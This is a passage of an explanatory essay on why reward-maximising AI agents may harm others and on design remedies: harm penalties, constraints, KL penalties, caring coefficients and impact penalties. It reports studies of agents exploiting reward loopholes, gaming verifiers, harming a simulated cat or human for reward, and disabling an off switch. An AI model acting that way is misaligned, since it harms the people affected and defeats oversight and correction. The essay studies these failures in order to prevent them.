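Some commenters point out that people plan well enough to build civilisations and yet are not usually ruthless. Byrnes replies that evolution gave people social instincts and that nobody yet knows how to build the equivalent into an AI, though he thinks a solution probably exists. The human example therefore shows that planning and concern for others can coexist, but not that they will when developers reward only results.

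Another commenter thinks it more likely than not that developers can keep AI kind by training its character at the start and throughout its later learning. In response, Byrnes imagines millions of language models sealed in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To invent new sciences there, they would have to keep learning from their own ideas, and they would need a way to choose which ideas to keep. He argues that only success at some objective could guide that choice reliably, and that the influence of human text would fade.

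The commenter replies that character training could remain part of every round. With a fixed amount $H$ of human text and an amount $N$ of new material, the human share is $H/(H+N)$, which approaches zero as $N$ grows. If a fifth of all new material is character training, human text and character training together never fall below a fifth of the total. This addresses dilution, but a fifth of the material may not have a fifth of the influence, especially if kindness conflicts with success.

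A further objection is that ruthlessness might not benefit the agent. Somebody who exploited friends whenever it was safe would end up with fewer close friends, and developers can examine an AI far more thoroughly than friends can examine each other. Byrnes answers that a capable ruthless agent can copy any behaviour that earns reward, so an honest agent could at best earn the same amount. His answer is convincing where developers see only behaviour, but less so if they can detect the motive and select against it.

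Byrnes's claim that there are only two routes to great ability is the weakest part of the argument. When a commenter challenged it, he said that if another promising approach existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. The commenter suggested letting a model think for a long time and training it on its own best writing. Byrnes expects the model's mistakes to accumulate, but acknowledges that experiments will settle this.

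### Do language models stay close to human data?

The mathematics of 2026 is a hard test for Byrnes's view of language models. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that by October AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and human experts had worked through the proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs.

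No human text contained this proof, and skilled mathematicians had failed to find one for 167 years, so language models can probably do more than repeat what people have done or take one small step beyond it. But the proof doesn't meet the sealed world's standard of no human help. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). We also can't tell from the proof how much of Claude's ability came from reinforcement learning. If much of it did, language models are already on the route that Byrnes thought less likely, and his prediction of ruthlessness can be tested on them sooner.

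One commenter objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, and Højmark and colleagues write that the leading laboratories are expanding it massively. Byrnes replies that reinforcement learning can use a large share of the computing power without producing a large share of the model's ability. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, even if the answer is 10,000 tokens long, whereas a model learning to predict the same text gets feedback on every token. Computing power is therefore a poor measure of reinforcement learning's influence, but a little information can still change behaviour a great deal, as the versions of o3 suggest.

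Byrnes has described two results that would count against his view. He would "definitely" be confused if a company trained a model by reinforcement learning alone, with no human text, and it turned out not to be ruthless. He would "probably" be confused if a model's written reasoning no longer resembled any language and the model was still not ruthless.

### When reward seeking matters

The wood-gathering argument needs only selection by reward, provided that the agent sometimes pulls down a shelter during training. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) gives an example with language models. Trained by reinforcement learning in four games with built-in loopholes, they often learned to exploit the loopholes without instructions to do so. Other conclusions need more:

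| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The agent learns to pull down shelters for one more log | Selection by reward |
| It thinks of a way to get logs that it never tried in training | Search, or a habit that carries over |
| It hurts the neighbour only when it believes the grader would reward this | Choices that depend on beliefs about reward |
| It seizes the camera to control its reward | Reward as a goal, whether as a means or an end |
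| It is selfish in the ordinary sense | Reward as an end, and as a benefit to the agent |

The difference also affects what happens when a designer corrects the reward. Suppose the designer starts subtracting 500 points for each ruined shelter. An agent with a habit of pulling down shelters will continue until further training weakens the habit. A reward seeker might stop as soon as it learned of the change, but it might start again if it believed that nobody was counting the ruined shelters.

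## Why is changing the reward the main lever, and what else can be changed?

Subtracting points for a ruined shelter changes the agent's reward, but a designer could change other parts of its decision problem instead. A reward maximiser's choice depends on the actions available, their consequences, the reward and the discount factor. Changing the discount factor wouldn't help with Plans A and B, because both deliver their wood at the same time. Changing any of the other three can protect the neighbour. A designer can also build an agent that does something other than maximise reward.

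### Putting a price on harm

The direct remedy is to subtract some multiple $w$ of the neighbour's loss from the reward. Plan A is still worth 100, and Plan B is now worth

$$101 - 500w$$

so the agent drops Plan B once $w$ exceeds 0.002. The agent can value its own logs almost 500 times as highly as hers and still leave the shelter alone, because it stood to gain so little.

Now suppose that the shelter is built of good timber and Plan B brings in 700 logs. The agent gains 600 logs by ruining her, so $w$ must exceed 1.2 to stop it, which means counting her logs for more than its own. In general, the weight must exceed the agent's gain divided by her loss, so no finite weight is high enough for every possible gain. At $w = 1$, the agent would still ruin her to get the 700 logs, which is the kind of trade-off that critics of utilitarianism object to.

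A price on her loss does have one great advantage, which is that it applies however the loss comes about. The agent pays the same amount whether it pulls the shelter down, burns it or floods it, as long as the reward function measures the loss correctly. (The formulas for counting other people's interests raise questions of their own.)

### Forbidding actions

The designer could instead delete "pull down the shelter" from the agent's set of actions. The agent then can't do it, whether the shelter would yield 101 logs or 7 million. This works well when there are few possible actions, as in chess.

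In a forest, the agent can do many other things. It might dig away the earth under a corner post and collect the log when the wall falls. If the digging takes effort equal to 0.2 logs, this plan is worth 100.8 and beats Plan A. The designer can forbid digging near shelters too, but the agent will use any remaining method that takes less than one log's worth of effort. When the shelter yields 700 logs, it will use any method that takes less than 600 logs' worth.

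Marklund and colleagues write that the number of possible strategies is vast, and that people want very capable AI because it might do things they do not know how to do. They distinguish objectives that score outcomes from objectives that score actions, such as imitating people. A list of permitted actions would avoid the gaps in a list of forbidden ones, but it would also exclude every good plan the designer had not thought of.

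In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) discourage harmful novelties without listing them, by designing an agent that considers a huge loss possible even though the true rewards are never negative. Once the agent has a long record of high rewards, it sees an untried scheme as a bad gamble. If the imagined loss were 1,000 logs, for example, the agent would refuse an untried plan that promised one extra log if it thought the chance of the loss was above about 0.09%. When the return it predicts falls below a fixed threshold, a trusted mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove, roughly, that the agent's own planning never brings about a simple kind of event before a mentor has done so. Once a mentor had pulled down a shelter, the guarantee would therefore no longer rule out the agent doing the same.

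### Changing the consequences

A designer can also leave the reward and the actions alone and change what happens afterwards. Suppose that the neighbour retaliates by taking 5 logs. Plan B then brings in only 96, so the agent prefers Plan A. But there may be another plan, in which the agent first blocks her path to the woodpile, at a cost of half a log:

| Plan | Logs gathered | Cost to the agent | Return |
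|---|---|---|---|
| A: leave the shelter alone | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B: pull it down and suffer retaliation | 101 | 5 | 96 |
| Block her path, then pull it down | 101 | 0.5 | 100.5 |

The agent blocks her path. Harsher retaliation would not help, because even if she could take 5,000 logs, the blocking plan would still be worth 100.5. She is safe only if blocking her would lose the agent more than one log. When the agent can block her, being able to retaliate leaves her worse off, because she loses her freedom of movement as well as her shelter.

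Wichers (2020) built a gridworld with this structure in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*. An agent earns reward by pressing a button to collect apples. If it takes too many, a simulated human becomes angry and starts taking them back, which reduces the agent's reward. A second button switches on an electric fence, which scares the human away the next time they try to take apples and then switches off. The agent loses reward at every step the fence is on, so the best strategy is to switch it on just before the human becomes angry.

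Wichers tested what the agents had learned about the human by using a small program to predict, from an agent's internal activity, whether the human was content or was angry or frightened off. The program scored 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.79 on agents that lost nothing when the human took apples, which Wichers says had "no reason to care" about the human's preferences. The agents therefore seem to have learned more about the human because of the threat of retaliation, but in this world the best use of that knowledge is to time the fence. Wichers did not measure how often the agents used what they knew. The proposed remedy is to extract the agent's knowledge of human preferences and use it as a new reward.

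### Setting a limit on harm

A designer who doesn't want to choose a price can choose a limit. In a constrained MDP, one reward function sets the objective and others restrict which policies the agent may use. For the wood example, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_{\text{logs}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{harm}}(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_{\text{logs}}$ is the average number of logs per trip, $J_{\text{harm}}$ is the neighbours' average loss per trip and $d$ is the limit. With $d = 0$, the agent chooses Plan A however much wood the shelter contains. But a limit of exactly zero may rule out everything, since even felling a distant grove has some chance of injuring a passer-by.

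Suppose the designer therefore allows an average loss of 50. The agent's best policy is then to follow Plan B, which destroys the neighbour's shelter, on one trip in ten, chosen at random. This gives an average loss of 50 and an average harvest of 100.1 logs. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a 2020 blog post, explains that the best policy in a constrained problem may have to be random. It adds that leaving decisions to chance raises questions of accountability.

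The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a penalty. The Lagrangian combines the objective and the limit in one formula:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_{\text{logs}}(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_{\text{harm}}(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

The number $\lambda$ (lambda), called a multiplier, is never negative. If it is fixed, $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so the agent simply maximises logs minus $\lambda$ times the harm. The multiplier is the price $w$ under another name. The difference is that the training program adjusts it, raising it when the harm is above the limit and lowering it when the harm is below:

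$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{harm} - d)\bigr)$$

In the example where the shelter makes Plan B worth 700 logs, let $\lambda$ start at 0 with a step size $\eta$ (eta) of 0.001. While the agent follows Plan B, the loss is 450 above the limit, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.45 a round. After three rounds it is 1.35, which is above the critical value of 1.2, and the agent switches to Plan A. The loss is now 50 below the limit, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.05 a round until the agent switches back to Plan B. Over many rounds the agent follows Plan B about a tenth of the time, as the limit allows. The designer doesn't need to know how much wood the shelter contains, but three neighbours lose their shelters before $\lambda$ is high enough to make the agent switch.

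No fixed multiplier would have produced this result. Below 1.2 the agent always follows Plan B, above 1.2 it never does, and at exactly 1.2 it is indifferent. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places and as much of the rest as possible in a third. It shows that no fixed combination of rewards for being in these places ensures that the agent does so. It also proves that, under certain conditions, an agent whose multipliers keep changing satisfies its limits in the long run and comes close to the best possible return, although it may never settle on a single policy.

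A limit also leaves some harm unpenalized. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the multiplier falls while the agent stays within the limit, which lets training concentrate on the main reward. If the agent cannot exceed the limit, the multiplier drops to zero and the agent has no reason to do less harm than the designer allows.

### Staying close to a reference policy

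Another approach is to start from a policy that rarely hurts anyone and penalise the agent for moving away from it. Developers of language models usually measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a reference policy $\pi_0$, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

where $\beta$ (beta) is the strength of the penalty. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) recalls that the best policy for this kind of problem has an exact formula. For a single choice between plans, it is

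$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference policy follows Plan B 0.1% of the time and Plan A otherwise. With $\beta = 1$, the one-log advantage multiplies the odds of Plan B by $e$, or about 2.7, so its probability rises only to 0.3%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same advantage multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the probability rises to 96%.

The neighbour is safer only because the reference policy seldom hurt her, and her safety depends on how much the agent would gain, regardless of her loss. If Plan B yields 700 logs, the agent is practically certain to choose it even with $\beta = 1$. To keep the probability of Plan B below 1%, the designer would need a $\beta$ of about 260. Such a strong penalty would also prevent useful learning. For example, the probability of a harmless new plan worth 100 extra logs would rise from 1% to only about 1.5%.

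Developers sometimes reset the reference policy to the latest version of the agent during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that $k$ resets should lead to the same policy as one round with a penalty $k$ times weaker. Ten rounds at $\beta = 1$ would therefore take Plan B to 96% as well, although each round looks cautious. In the paper's experiments, however, resets gave better true results than this reasoning predicts.

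If the reference policy never follows Plan B, the penalty for doing so is infinite and the agent never will either. But a language model's reference policy is usually an imitation of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a good imitator must be uncertain about what a person would do in an unfamiliar situation. It therefore gives some probability to acts that the person would never commit, and reinforcement learning can amplify that probability. For example, a woodcutter might never touch an inhabited shelter, but a model of the woodcutter that had never seen a shelter might give a 0.1% chance to touching one. With $\beta = 0.1$, reinforcement learning can raise that chance to 96%.

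Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised imitator. Once a simple event happens for the first time, a policy can get nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the imitator, and more training data barely helps. They also trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found that it exploited the fact that its reference model did not readily rule out simple behaviour. The results were bad but not catastrophic. They suggest using an imitator that requests help when uncertain, but their version is too demanding to compute exactly, so nobody could yet test it.

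Errors in the reward can also make the penalty ineffective. Suppose the log-counting program has a rare fault that awards a million points, and the reference policy triggers it once in a million trips. An agent that triggers it once in a thousand trips gains about 1,000 points per trip, while its KL divergence from the reference policy is less than 0.01. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are common enough, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy and being no more useful than it. When the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, a weak enough penalty leads to good results. The open-source reward models they tested seemed to be light-tailed, but they doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality.

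### Stopping at enough

A designer might also tell the agent to stop once it has enough wood. If 100 logs are enough and extra logs earn nothing, Plans A and B earn the same reward, so the agent might still choose Plan B.

As in the widget example, an agent can again have a reason to do harm when output varies. Suppose that 90 logs are enough, and that each plan's harvest follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Plan A reaches the target 84% of the time and Plan B 86%, so an agent that maximises its chance of reaching the target chooses Plan B. A commenter on the forum post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* points out that such an agent is still a maximiser, with a reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 for missing it. An agent that accepted any plan with at least an 80% chance would not be a maximiser, but it would accept both plans, so something else would have to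 decide between them.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an agent whose designer sets a target range for each of several measures. The agent looks for policies whose expected totals fall within all the ranges, then chooses among them by further safety criteria. If the ranges are 90 to 110 logs for the harvest and 0 to 5 for the neighbour's loss, Plan A qualifies and Plan B does not. The agent never converts her loss into logs, so a larger harvest cannot make up for the loss of her shelter. The designer still has to include her loss among the measures.

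A cap on reward can also fail because learning goes wrong. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also had artificial needs that built up over time, and they earned extra reward for relieving them. This extra reward could not exceed 0.75 per episode, and on every layout Metoyer checked, an agent could earn more by completing the task. Without an action that reset the needs, 71 of 80 agents learned the task, but only 2 of 80 did when Metoyer added one.

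The best policy would have used the shortcut once or twice and then gone on to the goal, so the agents failed because of how they learned, not because of what the reward favoured. Removing the shortcut solved the problem. Subtracting 0.1 points for each use also worked, and every run returned to the task. Subtracting 0.01 points was too little, and only 3 of 20 agents succeeded.

### Reward changes that alter nothing

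Some changes to a reward function make no difference to a reward maximiser. If the designer multiplies every reward by 10, Plan A is worth 1,000 and Plan B 1,010, and the agent still chooses Plan B. The same change does affect an agent with a KL penalty, because it is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by 10. If $\beta$ is 1, it raises the probability that the agent chooses Plan B from 0.3% to 96%.

Another harmless-looking change is potential-based shaping. Designers often add rewards for progress so that an agent learns faster, but these can backfire. One simulated agent that earned reward for cycling towards a goal learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward for progress again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential,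 and adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Each step takes back the potential that the step before it added. The discounted sum over a whole run is $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, provided that the potential is zero when the task ends. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other extra reward based on single steps is sure to have this property, apart from rescaling.

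This means that a designer can write what looks like a heavy penalty and protect nobody. Suppose the potential is 500 while the neighbour's shelter stands and 0 once it is down. Ignoring discounting, the agent loses 500 points at the moment it ruins the shelter. But if it spares the shelter, it loses 500 points when the task ends, because the potential must then drop to zero:

| Plan | Logs | When the shelter falls | When the task ends | Return |
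|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | −500 | −400 |
| B | 101 | −500 | 0 | −399 |

The agent still chooses Plan B. If the designer leaves out the charge at the end, the extra reward becomes an ordinary penalty and the agent chooses Plan A.

Shaping can still affect an agent that has to learn. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the choice of potential changes how quickly an agent learns, so it may affect which plan the agent finds first.

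### Aims that no reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some aims cannot be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the current step. One example is a gridworld agent that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. In another, the agent has two states and two actions and should take a different action in each state.

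The second example could describe a wish for fairness. Suppose that the agent passes an eastern and a western neighbour equally often, whatever it does. The designer wants it to take wood from exactly one of them, so that the other is left in peace, and does not mind which. Let $e_1$ and $e_0$ be the rewards for taking and not taking wood in the east, and $w_1$ and $w_0$ the same in the west. The two acceptable policies earn $e_1 + w_0$ and $e_0 + w_1$, and the two unacceptable ones earn $e_1 + w_1$ and $e_0 + w_0$. But

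$$(e_1 + w_0) + (e_0 + w_1) = (e_1 + w_1) + (e_0 + w_0)$$

so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. The designer can solve this by changing the state instead of the reward. If the state records whom the agent has already taken wood from, a reward can depend on that.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward function whenever one exists, provided that the environment is finite and the designer knows it completely. They tested the method on randomly chosen aims in very small environments, and in nearly every setting some aims had no suitable reward function. They prove that an aim can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer who doesn't know which forest the agent will work in may therefore be unable to write a reward that is sure to work.

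Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function puts everything on one scale, so it can only express aims in which any two outcomes are comparable. Some philosophers deny that values such as happiness and justice are comparable. Anyone who thinks no number of logs is equivalent to a person's home will think every value of $w$ is wrong, and may prefer a limit or a set of targets.

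### What every remedy needs to know

Suppose the forest contains two identical shelters, one abandoned and one inhabited, and that pulling down either yields one extra log. The agent's rewards are the same whichever shelter the neighbour lives in, so a training method that uses only those rewards has no basis for discouraging the destruction of one shelter rather than the other. If it does make the agent less likely to pull down one of them, that may protect the neighbour or only stop the agent from taking a log from the abandoned shelter.

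In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a result of this kind for language models that learn from an automatic checker. Some wrong answers pass the check, and no method that relies only on the checker's verdicts can guarantee to make these rarer without also losing correct answers. The same limit applies to penalties for moving away from a reference policy. They propose auditing some of the accepted answers and feeding the results back into training. Doing so reversed the trend in a language model whose reward had been rising while its accuracy fell.

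To protect the neighbour, the designer therefore needs information about harm, and the reward is usually the most convenient place to put it. The designer writes the reward function but does not control the forest, and a single penalty for harm covers methods of destruction that a list of banned actions would miss. Limits on harm require the same measurement of the neighbour's loss, and common training methods turn them into penalties anyway. In this sense, the reward is the main lever for an agent that maximises reward, provided that the designer can measure the harm and accepts that the agent will still cause it when the reward gained exceeds a finite penalty.

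The most serious alternative is to keep the agent close to a reference policy, which can contain information that nobody wrote down. People who cut wood avoid inhabited shelters though no designer listed the reasons, and an agent that starts by imitating them inherits some of that caution. Whether this helps depends on how good the starting behaviour is. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports an experiment in which training alone would have reduced cheating. A stronger KL penalty, which holds the agent closer to the reference policy, removed this benefit and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%.

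Changing the reward works more slowly once an agent has formed habits, because someone has to retrain the agent, whereas a lock on the shelter door works the same day. Developers of language models can also give a model new instructions as it acts.

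## How can a reward be written so that other people count?

A penalty for each ruined shelter protects the neighbour's shelter, but not her crops, tools or sleep. Researchers have therefore looked for more general terms to add to a reward. Some of these terms add other people's returns, so that whatever matters to those people affects the agent's choices. Others penalise the agent for changing the world, so the designer does not have to describe what anybody values.

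### Adding other people's returns

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues imagine a learning agent in a kitchen that university students share. The agent cooks first and the students come later, so it should leave the kitchen in a state that suits them. At each step, the agent gets its own reward $r_1$, multiplied by a weight $\alpha_1$. At the last step, it also gets a score $F$ for the state $s'$ that it leaves behind:

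$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s, a, s') + \gamma\, \alpha_2\, F(s')$$

The two weights are the caring coefficients. With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, the agent has only its original reward.

To define $F$, the designer lists possible value functions for whoever might come next. $V(s')$ is the return that such a person can expect from state $s'$, and $P(V)$ is the probability that this value function is the right one. The score can then be the expected return, the worst possible return, or the expected return with no credit for improvements on the starting state $s_0$:

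$$F_{\text{expected}}(s') = \sum_V P(V)\, V(s')$$

$$F_{\text{worst}}(s') = \min_{V:\, P(V) > 0} V(s')$$

$$F_{\text{no worse}}(s') = \sum_V P(V)\, \min\bigl(V(s'),\, V(s_0)\bigr)$$

Suppose the agent has finished with an axe that two neighbours share, and that each of them is equally likely to need it next. It can leave the axe in any of three places at no cost to itself. The second and third columns show how many logs each neighbour could then expect to gather:

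| Where the agent leaves the axe | East neighbour | West neighbour | Expected | Worst | No worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it found it | 60 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| By the eastern house | 90 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| By the western house | 45 | 50 | 47.5 | 45 | 42.5 |

An agent with the expected score leaves the axe by the eastern house, one with the worst-case score leaves it by the western house, and one with the no-worse score puts it back where it was.

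Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found the same pattern in a gridworld where six agents take turns to play with a doll. An agent with only its own reward has no reason to put the doll down, so it carries the doll away. With the expected score, the first agent's best policy is to leave the doll near most of the others. With the worst-case score, its best policy is to leave the doll where the longest walk to it is as short as possible. With the no-worse score, the agent leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of the others.

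The worst-case score considers every value function, however improbable, so one far-fetched possibility can decide where the agent puts the axe. The no-worse score lets the agent pull down the neighbour's shelter if it builds her one that is just as good. All three scores can also give the agent a reason never to finish. If the next person can expect a return of −50 whatever the agent does, an agent that can idle without penalty avoids the −50 by idling forever. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with the expected score if there is no discounting, every step gives the agent a negative reward, and it can always reach a state that ends the episode.

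### The price of returning a key

In the Minecraft-like world of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, agents make boxes in a factory that has only one key. Each agent needs a hammer, some wood and the key, and each step costs it 1 point. In one experiment, two agents work at the same time. The second follows a fixed routine, while the first learns from a reward that includes the second agent's reward at every step:

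$$\alpha_1\, r_1 + \alpha_2\, r_2$$

If the first agent leaves with the key, the second cannot make its box and loses 100 points. With $\alpha_1 = 1$, the first agent learned one of three policies, depending on $\alpha_2$:

| What the first agent does | Its return | Second agent's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
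| Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The points at which it switches follow from these returns. Returning the key is better than leaving with it when

$$-25 - 33\alpha_2 > -24 - 123\alpha_2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \alpha_2 > \tfrac{1}{90}$$

and letting the second agent go first is better still when

$$-33 - 25\alpha_2 > -25 - 33\alpha_2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \alpha_2 > 1$$

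Like the weight on the neighbour's logs, the caring coefficient sets how many points the agent will give up to save the other agent one point. The threshold of 1/90 is again the agent's gain divided by the other party's loss. An agent with a coefficient of 0.01 gives some weight to the second agent's return, but it still takes the key, just as an agent with a coefficient of zero would. At 0.02, it gives up 1 point to save the other agent 90. Above 1, it gives up 8 points to save the other agent 8, so the total stays the same.

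Making an agent care more about others can even lower the agents' total return. In a version where the agents worked one after the other, the first could give up 12 more points to carry extra wood to the factory for the second. With a high enough coefficient it did so, although the second could have fetched the wood itself while losing no more than 12 points, and their average return fell.

Separate coefficients for different people can have similar effects. In another gridworld, the shortest path to the exit crosses a garden, and the garden's owner loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through. The acting agent crosses the garden if its coefficient for the owner is 0 and walks around it if the coefficient is 1. If the coefficient is 10, the agent gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces a third agent to take the longer path. The fence prevents only one trespass, so it is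 worth building only if the coefficient is above 2.5 or a little more. When the fence is built, the two agents together lose more than 50 points to save the owner 20.

A designer can also make a coefficient negative, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn, and the agent will then work to make someone worse off. The refineries that earned their own profit minus their rival's in effect had a coefficient of −1 on the rival's profit.

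### Imagining a swap

These rewards require value functions or reward functions for the other parties. Empathic DQN, introduced in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), instead estimates another party's welfare from the agent's own experience. It builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network that estimates the Q-values. After each step, the program constructs an imaginary state in which the agent and the other party have swapped places, then uses the agent's own Q-values to estimate the return the agent could expect there.

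A second network combines the two estimates, and the agent acts on the result. The program trains this network towards the target

$$y_{\text{emp}} = \sigma\, y + (1 - \sigma)\, \gamma \max_a Q(s_{\text{swap}}, a)$$

where $y$ is the ordinary Q-learning target and $s_{\text{swap}}$ is the imaginary state. The number $\sigma$ (sigma) sets how selfish the agent is. At 1, this is ordinary Q-learning, and at 0 the agent considers only the other party.

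Bussmann and colleagues tested the method with a robot that shares a room with a cat. The robot earns 1 point for every step it stays in working order, up to 500 steps. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. A harmed cat leaves the room, which removes the only danger to the robot, so the robot gains by harming it. The coffee robot similarly gains by disabling the human. More selfish robots harmed the cat more often and survived longer. Less selfish ones learned more slowly but eventually found a way to survive without harming the cat.

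In a second test, a robot and a human collect nine batteries. The first battery each of them collects is worth 1 point to them, their second 0.9, and so on. A robot that took all nine would earn 5.4 points and leave the human with nothing. If the robot took five and the human four, they would earn 4.0 and 3.4, for a total of 7.4. Bussmann and colleagues report that the division was most equal when the robot gave both parties the same weight. More selfish robots took more, and a robot with a selfishness of 0.25 took fewer batteries than the human.

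Both tests suit the method because the same things are good or bad for both parties. The robot can count a collision as bad for the cat because collisions are bad for the robot. But a robot that earns points for plugging itself into a wall socket will also rate a cat as better off near a socket. The wood-gathering agent would rate the neighbour's situation by how many logs it could gather from where she is. It has never lost a point for being wet or cold, so it would not count leaving her in the rain as harm.

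Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method follows the golden rule of treating others as you would like to be treated, but they suggest that robots may often need the "platinum rule" of treating others as they would like to be treated. That would require finding out what the others want. The agent also had a good deal of help in the experiments, because the program already identified which object was the other party and could construct the swapped state even when the cat was outside the robot's field of view.

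### Penalising impact

An impact penalty needs no such knowledge of other people, at least in principle. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state is from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to outweigh the small gain from a shortcut that breaks a vase, but not the large gain from making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

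A simple way to measure the difference is to check whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, but the penalty is then the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. In the box test, the agent cannot restore the exact starting position whichever way it pushes the box. Even on the safe route, where it could push the box back, the agent would end up on the other side of the box. The penalty is therefore the same on both routes, so the agent takes the short one and leaves the box in the corner.

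Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed, is more sensitive. It is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach every possible state $x$:

$$d_{\text{RR}}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\bigl(\text{Reach}(s'; x) - \text{Reach}(s; x),\ 0\bigr)$$

In the simplest version, $\text{Reach}(s; x)$ is 1 if the agent can get from $s$ to $x$ and 0 otherwise. In a discounted version, the value is lower for states that take longer to reach.

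Suppose the forest has ten possible states, and the neighbour's shelter is standing in four of them. If the agent pulls the shelter down and cannot rebuild it, those four states become unreachable and $d_{\text{RR}}$ is 0.4. If the penalty is applied once, the agent gives up its extra log whenever $\beta$ is above 2.5. The designer doesn't have to mention the neighbour or put a value on her home.

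Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with made-up goals. It uses $N$ auxiliary reward functions and measures how much the agent's actions change the return it could get under each of them:

$$d_{\text{AU}}(s; s') = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl| V_i(s') - V_i(s) \bigr|$$

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the method in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). They view reward design as a repeated game in which the designer corrects the reward after seeing what the agent does. A correction comes too late if the agent has already made the right goal impossible. An agent that keeps many arbitrary goals achievable will often keep the right one achievable too, even though nobody knows what it is. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner calls it surprising that this works even with randomly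 generated reward functions, which contain no information about what the designer wants.

The vertical bars mean that gains add to the penalty as well as losses. If the values of four auxiliary goals change by 0, 2, −3 and 1, the penalty is 1.5, whereas a penalty for losses alone would be 0.75. The difference matters when the agent can increase its own power. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that could disable an off switch, measuring change against a baseline in which the agent does nothing. Agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, but agents penalized for any change did not. However, a penalty for any change also discourages improvements.

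A third approach rewards the agent for leaving future tasks achievable. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, the extra reward is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i P(i)\, V_i^*(s)$$

where task $i$ is to reach one particular state, $P(i)$ is the probability that somebody will ask for it, and $V_i^*(s)$ is the best return the agent could get on it from $s$. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1 - \gamma$ before that. An agent that breaks a vase loses the reward for every future task that involves the vase, such as putting flowers in it.

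### Compared with what?

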